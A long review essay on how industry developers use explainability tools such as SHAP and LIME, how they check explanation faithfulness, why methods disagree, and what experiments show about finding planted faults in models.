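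Two other tasks had little support from tools. Many interviewees called comparing models essential because they were always choosing between versions, but Hong and colleagues found no established method for it. Tracing faults after release was also hard, because a fault might lie in the surrounding software. One lead data scientist had asked a colleague to check a model's settings before it went live, and the colleague said to reuse the previous ones. When something then goes wrong, developers must first find out whether the fault is in the model or the data pipeline, and a feature attribution explains only the model.

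### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what has changed since then. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, explainability, privacy, safety and similar concerns. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies, published between 2018 and August 2025, in which researchers questioned or observed people who build AI in industry, and excluded papers that only proposed a tool. Two reviewers annotated the papers, and the whole team then helped group the findings into themes.

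In studies published before 2022, practitioners who wanted to make a model understandable mostly improvised, with little guidance or support. In studies published since 2023, the work looks more planned. Organisations set goals for explainability and audit it internally, and those in healthcare and finance more often assign people to design explanations with domain experts. The review reports a similar change in documentation.

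Familiarity with the software has also grown. Participants in the early studies had often never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. More recent participants use such toolkits at work, including IBM's explainability toolkit, and some adapt SHAP and LIME output for particular audiences, as Habiba and colleagues found in interviews with German practitioners.

This is the best available evidence of a trend, but it is thinner than one would expect from the number 161. For its general claim about explainability, the review cites seven early studies, including the interview study by Hong and colleagues, and seven later ones. The early evidence on toolkits is mostly about software for measuring fairness rather than explaining predictions.

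Most of the evidence also comes from interviews. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Three observed practitioners as they worked, and two ran controlled experiments. An interviewee may describe their company's explainability policy, but an interviewer can't easily check whether anyone followed it. The participants were mostly Western, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for how many studies had participants from the United States, 130 in one passage and 38% in another.

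### Different people or changed people?

Researchers questioned different people in the early and late studies, which could by itself produce a trend. Many early researchers showed practitioners a new tool and asked for their opinion, so naturally few had used it. Later researchers could recruit people with dedicated responsible-AI jobs, and Deng and colleagues list a range of these roles from recent studies.

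Reported use of explanation tools can rise between studies because the later study interviews more specialists. Suppose that 10% of ordinary data scientists and 80% of responsible-AI specialists use the tools, and that these rates stay constant. A study of 90 ordinary data scientists and 10 specialists would find that 17% of participants use the tools, while a later study of 40 ordinary data scientists and 60 specialists would find 52%. Part of the rise would be real if companies had hired more specialists in the meantime, but researchers can't estimate that hiring from a sample they recruited through contacts and referrals.

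Interviewing the same people again removes this problem. The review describes one study that did this, in which Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They felt that AI ethics had come to matter more. This is stronger evidence of change than any comparison between separate samples, but it concerns attitudes, and someone can take AI ethics more seriously without using an explanation tool. The 26 were also three years further into their careers, which may have changed what they noticed.

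### Recruiting by interest and recruiting by job

The individual studies disagree widely about how much practitioners use these tools, and some of the disagreement seems to come from recruitment.

*Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis done in connection with the Dutch bank ING, is one of the few studies to observe data scientists. Baghele first interviewed data scientists, then watched ten participants use either SHAP or a generalized additive model. They knew SHAP better than the generalized additive model, and some did not use the tools to their full potential. When a chart was unclear, they relied on intuition and began to doubt the explanation, the data or the model. Some also wanted to talk to colleagues in other roles before they trusted an explanation. The sample is tiny, but the findings suggest that access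 to a tool doesn't determine how much data scientists benefit from it.

For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 people, recruited because they built such systems, regardless of their interest in explanations. Most came from the code-sharing site GitHub or from MoovAI, a Canadian company that was a partner in the study. Only one interviewee reported using explanation techniques in a live system to increase trust, though the interviews covered quality problems of every kind, so others may have used the techniques without mentioning it.

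Some of the others had tried the tools and distrusted them. One looked at SHAP-style values and saw that an input raised the prediction when it should have lowered it. "It produces more questions than answers," the practitioner said. Such a result can mean that either the explanation or the model is wrong. The tool is meant to help find errors in the model, but it is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the two is wrong. Another interviewee thought the explanations got worse as the number of inputs grew. Côté and colleagues report that such practitioners avoid the tools where the stakes are high. One preferred an interpretable model for an application under regulatory constraints.

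Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) report quite different results in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Natural language processing is the use of software to handle text, for example to match CVs to jobs or detect hate speech. The researchers looked for people with experience of both language processing and explainability, contacted 94 and interviewed 15, about two thirds from industry and the rest academics. All 15 had used SHAP or LIME.

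The interviewees had been chosen for this experience, so the figure does not show how common the tools are. Seven said explainability was a main requirement in their projects, five said it was an extra feature and three said it was not a consideration. The seven included people working in finance, medicine and recruitment. One interviewee said that in insurance projects the tools had helped show why a model accepted or rejected a claim.

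Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were insufficient for their goals. They complained of long computing times, poorly maintained software and the lack of an agreed way to judge whether an explanation is good. They also found it infeasible to explain a large language model with the usual methods. A count of adopters would not show that these experienced users kept working with tools they found inadequate.

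News organisations still made almost no use of explainability tools in 2026. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff who build or manage article recommendation software at nine organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times. None of the organisations explicitly said it used explanation algorithms for any purpose. The answers may be incomplete, because one product manager didn't know but thought the engineers "probably use everything".

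Debugging was mostly manual. Two engineers described picking a few users and checking what the system had recommended to them, or looking at what similar users had read. Three organisations had internal dashboards that let editors see what the system was doing. A data scientist said these reviews helped catch inappropriate pairings. In one case, the recommender linked an article about arson attacks at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day because both concerned Jewish people. The editors caught the problem by looking at the recommendation itself, without an explanation of how the model had produced it.

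News recommendation may be an especially unlikely place to find explanation tools, since a poor suggestion does much less harm than a wrongly refused loan. Two of the nine organisations did not personalise recommendations at all, and an engineer at one of them said that a simple design made explanations less necessary. But the study is recent and its participants run real systems with large audiences, so if explanation tools had become routine in machine learning generally, Kareem and colleagues should have found more of them.

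### Counting firms

Interviews can show how people use a tool, but to estimate what proportion use it, researchers need a defined group that includes non-users. A survey in *Position* (2026), for example, reached 34 users of post-hoc methods and nine people who used only interpretable models, so it can't yield an adoption rate.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of these firms, 75% were using AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, at 72%, and Shapley values, which SHAP computes, at 64%. More than half used at least three methods.

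That makes about 72 firms, or roughly 61% of respondents. This share is far higher than in news organisations or among Côté and colleagues' interviewees, and it fits the 2020 reports of strict internal audits in finance.

The survey counts a firm as an adopter if it uses at least one explainability method anywhere, so the 81% figure doesn't show how many AI systems are explained. The median number of AI uses per firm was nine. If every firm had exactly nine and each adopter explained only one, the survey would still report 81%, but only 9% of systems would have any explanation. The real share is probably much higher, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it. They also don't distinguish a bank that tried SHAP on a pilot project from one that requires it before every release. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of all uses, and the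 81% could be accurate even if no firm had explained any of them.

Firms that used explanation methods did not always feel they understood their AI. In the same survey, 46% of firms that used or planned to use AI said they only partially understood the technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding mainly to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. LIME can in principle explain a bought model if the supplier permits thousands of queries, but the results won't show what data the model learned from.

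The Bank of England published the latest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of firms use AI. The 81% figure from 2024 covered only firms that were using AI then, so it may not hold for those that have started since.

### What decides how far a tool gets

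Put together, the studies give a rough idea of how common each level of use is:

| Level of use | Evidence | How common it seems |
|---|---|---|
| Tried once | Experiments with LIME and SHAP in Hong and colleagues; distrust after trying in Côté and colleagues | Common among people with an interest in explainability |
| Used in debugging | Five of eight deployed examples in Bhatt and colleagues; mostly manual checks in Kareem and colleagues | Varies greatly by field |
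| Required before release | A main requirement for seven of 15 in Dhaini and colleagues; audits in Deng and colleagues | Mostly in finance, healthcare and other high-stakes fields |
| Shown to users | One of 42 in Côté and colleagues | Rare |

Regulation is probably the main reason explanations become a requirement. It prompted the internal audits in finance, and in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners cited the risk of breaking the law to win support for responsible-AI work. The argument worked best in organisations that already had legal and compliance departments. Laws that had not yet taken effect, including the EU's AI Act, also helped. All of those studies predate the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the delay may have made the argument less persuasive.

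A legal duty to explain doesn't necessarily lead to more use of explanation tools. The practitioner who chose an interpretable model because of regulatory constraints avoided SHAP because they took explainability seriously. A formal requirement also doesn't guarantee that anyone can meet it. The review found that firms in finance, recruitment and healthcare often required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise to do it, and the same could easily happen with explainability.

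**Client demand** can have a similar effect. Two reviewed studies found that explainability work gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. In the language-processing study, a data scientist at a consultancy said some clients were afraid of black boxes, and explanations reassured them enough to go ahead. The explanations helped make sales, a benefit that managers can easily see.

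News organisations saw no such demand. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, got in touch about their recommender in the first year after it went live. Another team discussed explanations about twice a year and remained unconvinced that readers wanted them. Some worried that explanations would only attract complaints. But the lack of requests is weak evidence that readers don't want explanations, because people rarely ask for something they have never seen. The clinicians in Norway who assessed infants for cerebral palsy, for example, couldn't say what they needed until they had worked with a prototype.

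**Training** affects how well people use explainability tools after installing them. More than 120 of the 161 reviewed papers report that practitioners lacked expertise for responsible-AI work, even when it was part of their job. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that some data scientists misread the tools. Other practitioners understood the output but couldn't explain it. Data scientists and engineers often had no training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to designers, managers or compliance staff. People interviewed by Hong and colleagues called this a "curse of knowledge", because model builders find it hard to guess what others don't know. This may be one reason explanations stay with engineers, who can use a rough chart that would confuse a loan officer.

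**Time** is scarce, mostly for reasons unrelated to explainability. Product teams usually set the schedules and budgets for responsible-AI staff, who can therefore manage only quick checks. The news organisations were busy with old infrastructure and disconnected data systems. One had a data science team of four, all of whom had to be generalists, and even engineers who liked the idea of explanations put other projects first. According to Deng and colleagues, start-ups have less time than large technology companies because they have to survive and seldom have a dedicated team. The tools also take time to use. A data scientist who has to repair an abandoned software package to get a chart may reasonably decide to check a few cases by hand instead.

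Whether explainability tools enter development workflows depends largely on management support, since managers allocate staff and hours. More than 120 of the reviewed papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other development. But enthusiasm from senior managers isn't enough. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and it sometimes became a formality. An earlier study at the BBC, which Kareem and colleagues cite, found that the broadcaster's official principles included transparency and explainability, but its teams interpreted them differently.

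These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. A large bank has a regulator, a compliance department, trained specialists and a budget, while a four-person news team may have none of them. The interviews suggest that whether a company demands explanations depends mostly on regulation and clients, and that whether developers learn anything from producing them depends on training and time. If so, a new law could quickly increase the number of explanation reports without making developers any better at finding faults in their models.

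## How do developers choose an explanation method and check that it is right?

A data scientist who has the time and permission to run an explanation tool still has to choose one. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project where they had used post-hoc explanation methods. The respondents named 40 different methods. Feature attribution was the most common kind, but the 24 respondents who used it named 16 different techniques.

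Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 wanted to increase trust, and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model (people could give more than one answer). Only three mentioned compliance with regulations, which may be because 24 of the respondents worked in universities and only six in industry. There is evidence that regulation drives the use of explanations in banks.

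| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| | Friendly interface for end users | 23.5% |
| How did you check the explanations? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks from the problem's own field | 38.2% |
| | A quantitative metric | 35.3% |
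| | A user study | 11.8% |
| | No check, but they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| | No check, and unsure if they were correct | 8.8% |

Choosing a popular, well-documented package is reasonable because other users have probably found many of its bugs, but popularity doesn't show that a method suits the question at hand.

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, has a more serious weakness, because an explanation can match what experts expect without describing what the model does. If a loan model relied on the collections department's reference numbers, an experienced loan officer would accept a wrong explanation that listed income and debt, and would find the correct one absurd. Eight people (23.5%, the last two rows of the table) ran no check at all, and five of them trusted the explanations because they matched expectations.

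Fifteen respondents said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 respondents found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found that practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misread. The sample is also small. The 29.4% who cited rigorous research are ten people, and even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 46%.

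Another nine respondents used only interpretable models. Six of them cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice. None used a quantitative metric, presumably because the model itself serves as the explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers conclude that the field should work on definitions and evaluation before producing more methods.

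They also discuss three objections to this conclusion. Existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on, quick improvised methods may help practitioners sooner, and deep learning succeeded long before anyone could explain why. They reply to the last objection that anyone could measure progress in deep learning by checking whether predictions improved, but explanation research has no such clear measure. This reply seems fair, because the available tests of faithfulness can give opposite results for the same explanation.

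### Removing the inputs ranked highest

The most common kind of test goes like this:

1. Rank the inputs by the size of their attributions.
2. Remove the top one from the case, usually by replacing it with an average or neutral value.
3. Run the model again and record how far the prediction moves.
4. Remove the next input, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should move faster than it does when inputs go in random order.

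The opposite version keeps only the top inputs and checks that the prediction stays about the same. The two versions are not interchangeable. Suppose a model starts at a 10% risk of default. It adds 25 percentage points if heavy debt appears in either the bank's own records or the credit bureau's, and 15 for a missed payment. An applicant with all three entries has a predicted risk of 50%. One explanation gives the bank's debt record as the main reason, and another gives the missed payment.

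| Main reason given | Risk after removing it | Risk when only it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's debt record | 50% | 35% |
| Missed payment | 35% | 25% |

Removing the missed payment lowers the risk, while removing the bank's record changes nothing because the bureau's record remains. The second explanation therefore scores better on the removal test, but the first scores better on the keep-only test because 35% is closer to 50% than 25% is.

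Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures. Two are versions of the tests above. The third, infidelity, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

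Here $x$ is the case, $f$ the model, $I$ a random change to the inputs and $\phi$ the list of attributions. The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. A lower value is better, but the value depends on which random changes the developer tries.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that developers must justify those choices by how the explanation will be used. They apply this argument to a US bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons that lenders give in notices to refused applicants. The rules and purposes of the notices support some of the procedure's choices and leave others open. In the example above, an applicant who wants to know what to fix would probably care more about the removal test.

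The value used to replace removed inputs matters too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with this value. Replacement can also create impossible cases, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data contains no such people, so the model's prediction may jump because the case is strange, even if the removed input was unimportant.

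One remedy is to remove the top-ranked inputs from the whole dataset, train a new model and see whether its accuracy falls further than after random removal. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random on this test. But the new model can learn to use the credit bureau's record once the bank's is gone, so an input the original model relied on may look unimportant. The test therefore shows which inputs carry information that others lack. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Smaller is Better* (2025) avoids it by using a variant called ROAD, which replaces the removed inputs with noisy estimates.

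### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. The developer explains a prediction, replaces the numbers the model learned in training with random ones, and explains the model's prediction for the same image again. The developer can replace the numbers all at once or layer by layer. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned.

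In a companion test, the developer trains a second model on shuffled labels, for example by assigning "repaid" and "defaulted" to the loan model's past borrowers at random. This test suits models made of decision trees, which have no layers of weights to randomise.

Two well-known image methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which collects published results for many methods, lists none for SHAP or LIME on either test, so a bank would have to run the tests itself.

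Passing the test doesn't prove much. A faulty program that reversed the sign of every contribution would pass because its output would still change along with the model, even though it would wrongly show debts as having helped applicants.

### Repeating the explanation

The easiest check is to rerun the method on the same case, since LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs of SHAP gave substantially different explanations of the same prediction, including in an example from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers used 100 background cases per explanation, a number common in the official tutorials, so a developer who copies a tutorial may see similar variation. For models made of decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP avoids most of this variation by computing the values exactly.

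A stricter check is to change the case slightly and compare the explanations. If an applicant's income goes from €30,000 to €30,010, the reasons for the score should stay nearly the same. But if the model has a cut-off at €30,005, the explanation should change. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, allow for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output.

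An explanation method can be stable without being faithful to the model. For example, a program that printed "low income" as its explanation for every applicant would be perfectly stable. Making small changes to input values also doesn't test the effect of the data's format. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP is sensitive to how developers encode an input, such as whether they enter age as an exact number or an age band.

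### Comparing with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real black-box model, but a developer can test an explanation method on a model built so that the correct explanation is known. The simplest such model is a weighted sum, where each input's contribution follows from the formula. A more realistic test is to plant a shortcut by adding a meaningless code to the files of most past borrowers who defaulted. The developer then trains the model and confirms that adding or deleting the code changes its predictions. A good explanation method should rank the code among the most important inputs.

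The main limitation is that the planted fault must resemble the one the developer fears. A method that finds one strong code could still miss a weak bias spread over ten inputs.

Known-answer tests can show that an explanation method does barely better than chance on some inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit, and checked whether SHAP picked out the internal features of a language model that the edit affected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted content and 0.520 when it removed content. The reference answers were imperfect too, because the measure of the model's behaviour moved in the expected direction in only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals.

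Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, propose a different use of a transparent model, in which the developer trains a generalized additive model on the same data as the black box and compares their accuracy. If the additive model is as accurate, the developer can generally trust SHAP's explanations of the black box. If it is clearly less accurate, the black box probably relies on combinations of inputs, whose effects SHAP has to divide among the individual inputs. The additive model would be less accurate in the earlier toy example, where debt matters far more for applicants with a missed payment. The check is less reassuring when inputs are strongly correlated, because SHAP can then mislead even if the black box only adds up the separate effects of each input.

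### One debt in two columns

Take a score that simply adds points. For one applicant, a short time in the job puts the predicted risk 4 points above the average, and high debt adds another 6. The bank then buys data from a second source, and the applicant's debt now appears in two columns that are practically identical for everyone. Training can split the 6 points between the columns in many ways without changing any real applicant's prediction. These are the SHAP values for three possible splits, as the software usually computes them:

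| What the model learned | Short time in job | Debt, column 1 | Debt, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only column 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Uses both equally | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Overweights column 1 and corrects with column 2 | 4 | 9 | −3 |

The second row lists the job as the top reason for the high risk, although debt matters more. In the third, one record of the debt seems to have helped the applicant. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP produces both results when inputs are correlated.

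The tests above could easily miss the problem. In the second row, removing the job information lowers the risk by 4 points, while removing either debt column lowers it by only 3, which seems to confirm the misleading order.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what SHAP should assume about inputs it treats as unknown. The values in the table come from the interventional version, which fills in unknown inputs with values from other applicants and ignores correlations. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP software use this version by default. The conditional version uses what the known inputs reveal about the unknown ones. Once one debt column is known, the other adds nothing, so whichever comes first gets all 6 points. Averaged over both orders, each column gets 3. This holds for all three models, including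 the one that never uses column 2. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) calls the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data".

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find fault with both versions. With the conditional version, the result depends on whether the developer counts a duplicate as a separate input. If the developer leaves column 2 out of the explanation, debt returns to 6 points and the top of the list, although every prediction stays the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could therefore differ if only one included a perfect stand-in for a sensitive trait such as race.

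The interventional version has to run the model on impossible applicants, whose debt is high in one column and low in the other. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not impossible ones, so that the discrimination doesn't show up in the explanations.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Switching to the conditional version doesn't help when two inputs have equal effects, because retraining the model can still flip their order.

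In this example, the two debt columns always add up to 6, so a developer who combines them before ranking gets the right order every time. The total might not stay constant if the model also used combinations of inputs. The credit-scoring researchers instead dropped the lower-ranked input of each highly correlated pair. They never dropped any of the ten most important inputs, because doing so often made the model less accurate, but those ten are also the most likely to appear in a refusal letter.

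### When methods disagree

Many developers run more than one method in the hope that the results will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups, so these rates are probably much higher than among data scientists in general.

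Nearly all the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked at which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Suppose SHAP's top three inputs are a missed payment, debt and income, while LIME's are debt, a missed payment and age. They share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 0.67. No input has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is zero. Two other measures also require the signs to match, and the last two compare the order of any inputs the developer cares about.

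The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including German Credit and records of criminal defendants. Disagreement was generally moderate to high, but it varied a lot:

- For a neural network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1.
- On images divided into large patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
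- Two other methods that score individual pixels had a rank correlation of almost zero.
- Methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit than on the defendants' data, possibly because it has 20 inputs instead of seven.

In a second study, 25 people, about half of them academics, compared pairs of explanations that the researchers had picked because they disagreed. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time. They often justified their choices by citing a method's theory or publication date, or by saying that one explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen said they also encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear way to settle them, and only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity (also called faithfulness).

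Those two had the more principled approach, but it might not have settled the matter, since the measures can conflict too. A good score also doesn't mean that people will find an explanation useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants of SHAP in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Standard faithfulness scores poorly predicted how clear the reviewers found an explanation or how confident they felt in their decisions.

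### SHAP against LIME in a cybersecurity tool

In *More Questions than Answers*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) show what can happen when users see explanations that disagree. Their team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory added explanations to a tool for cybersecurity analysts. The tool used a neural network that others had built to judge whether a Python file contained machine learning, so that analysts could decide what needed further testing. The team used both SHAP and LIME to highlight words that counted for or against the network's answer, partly in case one method was wrong.

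In some files, SHAP marked certain words as strong support for the model's answer while LIME marked the same words as strong evidence against it. This confused users, and the researchers suspect it can make people distrust the model itself. The highlights were still of some use, as they prompted one user to ask whether the network should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python code. These are early impressions from demonstrations, without a formal evaluation, and the paper doesn't explain the contradictions.

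*Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests an order for investigating why two explanation methods conflict. The developer first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, such as single words. The developer then compares what each method puts in place of a missing word, and finally reruns both with many more samples to see whether the conflict was only noise. If the conflict remains after these checks, the methods really do disagree.

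Many conflicts would probably disappear at the second step, because the methods measure different things. For an applicant with very little debt, two methods can give numbers with opposite signs and both be correct. A method that measures the effect of slightly more debt gives a positive number because more debt means more risk, while SHAP gives a negative one because this applicant's debt is below average.

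Agreement between methods supports an explanation, but it can also mislead. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing SHAP and LIME, treats agreement as evidence that an explanation isn't a quirk of one technique, and cautions that it doesn't prove the relationship the explanation describes is correct. SHAP and LIME both query the model on artificial cases, so if the model behaves oddly on those cases, both methods can mislead in the same way.

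## Do explanation tools help developers find faults?

Developers can miss a fault even when an explanation is faithful, because they have to look at the explanation, notice something odd and work out what has gone wrong. The better evidence on whether explanations help comes from experiments in which researchers plant a fault, give people a tool and count how many find it. Developers often say in interviews that explanations help them find faults, but they can't report the ones they missed.

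### Planted faults in census data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind with data scientists, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built these problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model, six with charts of a generalized additive model and five with SHAP charts of a black-box model. They answered questions about each problem area and got credit for finding a problem if they voiced any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests.

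| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." counted as different | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns both recorded education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in four rough bands | 3 |
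| Outdated data | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 |
| Too few cases | How could the model improve, judging by 20 wrong predictions? | 8 |

The last two rows barely test the tools, since a data scientist could answer both questions from general knowledge. The first four rows are faults in the data, and participants found them in 11 of a possible 44 cases. The questions had already pointed them to the right input (one was about how age related to income), so developers working alone might well find fewer. Yet participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

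Some participants saw the effect of the age fault in the charts but didn't recognise it as a problem. Filling in 38 as the age made the predicted chance of a high income spike at 38, and the charts showed this. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it," and decided that it made sense. Another ran a separate test on the data, saw that it agreed with SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" The test and SHAP were bound to agree because the model had learned from the same faulty data. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Kaur and colleagues call this over-trust, meaning that people relied on the tools more than their understanding justified. Two other participants made little use of a tool that didn't explain things as they had expected.

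The researchers then used the same data and models in a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The group with the rearranged charts was less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they noticed something wrong. But they didn't rate it significantly less ready for release, and they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. One of them explained the rearranged inputs in terms of who earns well and said they made "actual sense". Across all versions, about two thirds of participants rated the model highly for readiness.

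Few participants could say what the charts meant. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% accurately described what the scores on the axis represented, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all.

People who used the generalized additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, and scrambled charts made them more sceptical of the model. This favours interpretable models, although the two packages also draw different charts and the underlying models differed. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts better and gave the model lower ratings. The paper calls the link between experience and lower confidence in the model strong, but the correlation was −0.27, so experience accounts for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant who did worry about the spike in the late thirties had two months' experience.

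### A smaller test with house prices

In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 21 people to check a model of Californian house prices using LIME and SHAP. Fourteen were computer science students, and the rest were software developers, data scientists and academic researchers. In a quarter of the areas with expensive homes, Weber had replaced the income figures. Weber had also swapped the names of the inputs for longitude and number of households. After the swap, latitude still seemed very important but longitude hardly seemed to matter, which ought to look strange in a model of house prices. Two participants found one of the faults using SHAP, and one did using LIME. Participants had high confidence in the model with both tools.

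If all 21 people tried SHAP on the faulty data, two finds is a success rate of about 10%, and the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. That is enough to reject the claim that most such people would find these faults with SHAP. The evidence is far too limited to rank the two tools, and because only seven participants weren't students, we can conclude almost nothing about experienced developers. Neither Weber nor Kaur and colleagues had a group that searched without an explanation tool, so we can't tell from their results whether the tools helped a little, did nothing or made people worse at spotting faults.

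A 2026 fraud-detection experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did include that comparison. Reviewers judged some cases with a SHAP explanation and others without one. No variant of SHAP made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. This result applies only loosely to developers, because the reviewers were judging payments rather than looking for faults in the model that flagged them. It does suggest that some of the confidence in the other two studies came simply from seeing an explanation.

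### Which faults show up in a heat map

Some faults may be easier to see than others. In image models, a feature attribution is usually a heat map that marks the pixels that most influenced the model's prediction. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted four kinds of fault in image models and compared the heat maps from methods including LIME and SHAP. The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw heat maps from three of the methods and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

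| Fault | What the heat maps showed | How the testers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| All birds in training had a sky background, all dogs a bamboo forest | Weight on the background | Unsure |
| 10% of training images had the wrong label | Almost the same picture as with the right label | Rejected the model because of its wrong predictions |
| The model had lost some of its learned numbers | No change, for some methods | Rejected it because of its wrong predictions |
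| Images of a kind the model had not learned | Often a normal-looking picture | Rejected it because of its wrong predictions |

The heat maps revealed one of the four faults, a model's reliance on backgrounds, and it was the fault that left testers least certain. Their median rating for that model was 2 with two of the methods and 3 with the third, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most of them said the heat map hadn't highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With the other three faults, they mostly ignored the heat maps because the animals had obviously wrong names. This result may not apply to tasks where testers can't recognise a wrong answer. A loan officer, for example, can't tell from an application that its predicted risk should be 12% instead of 40%.

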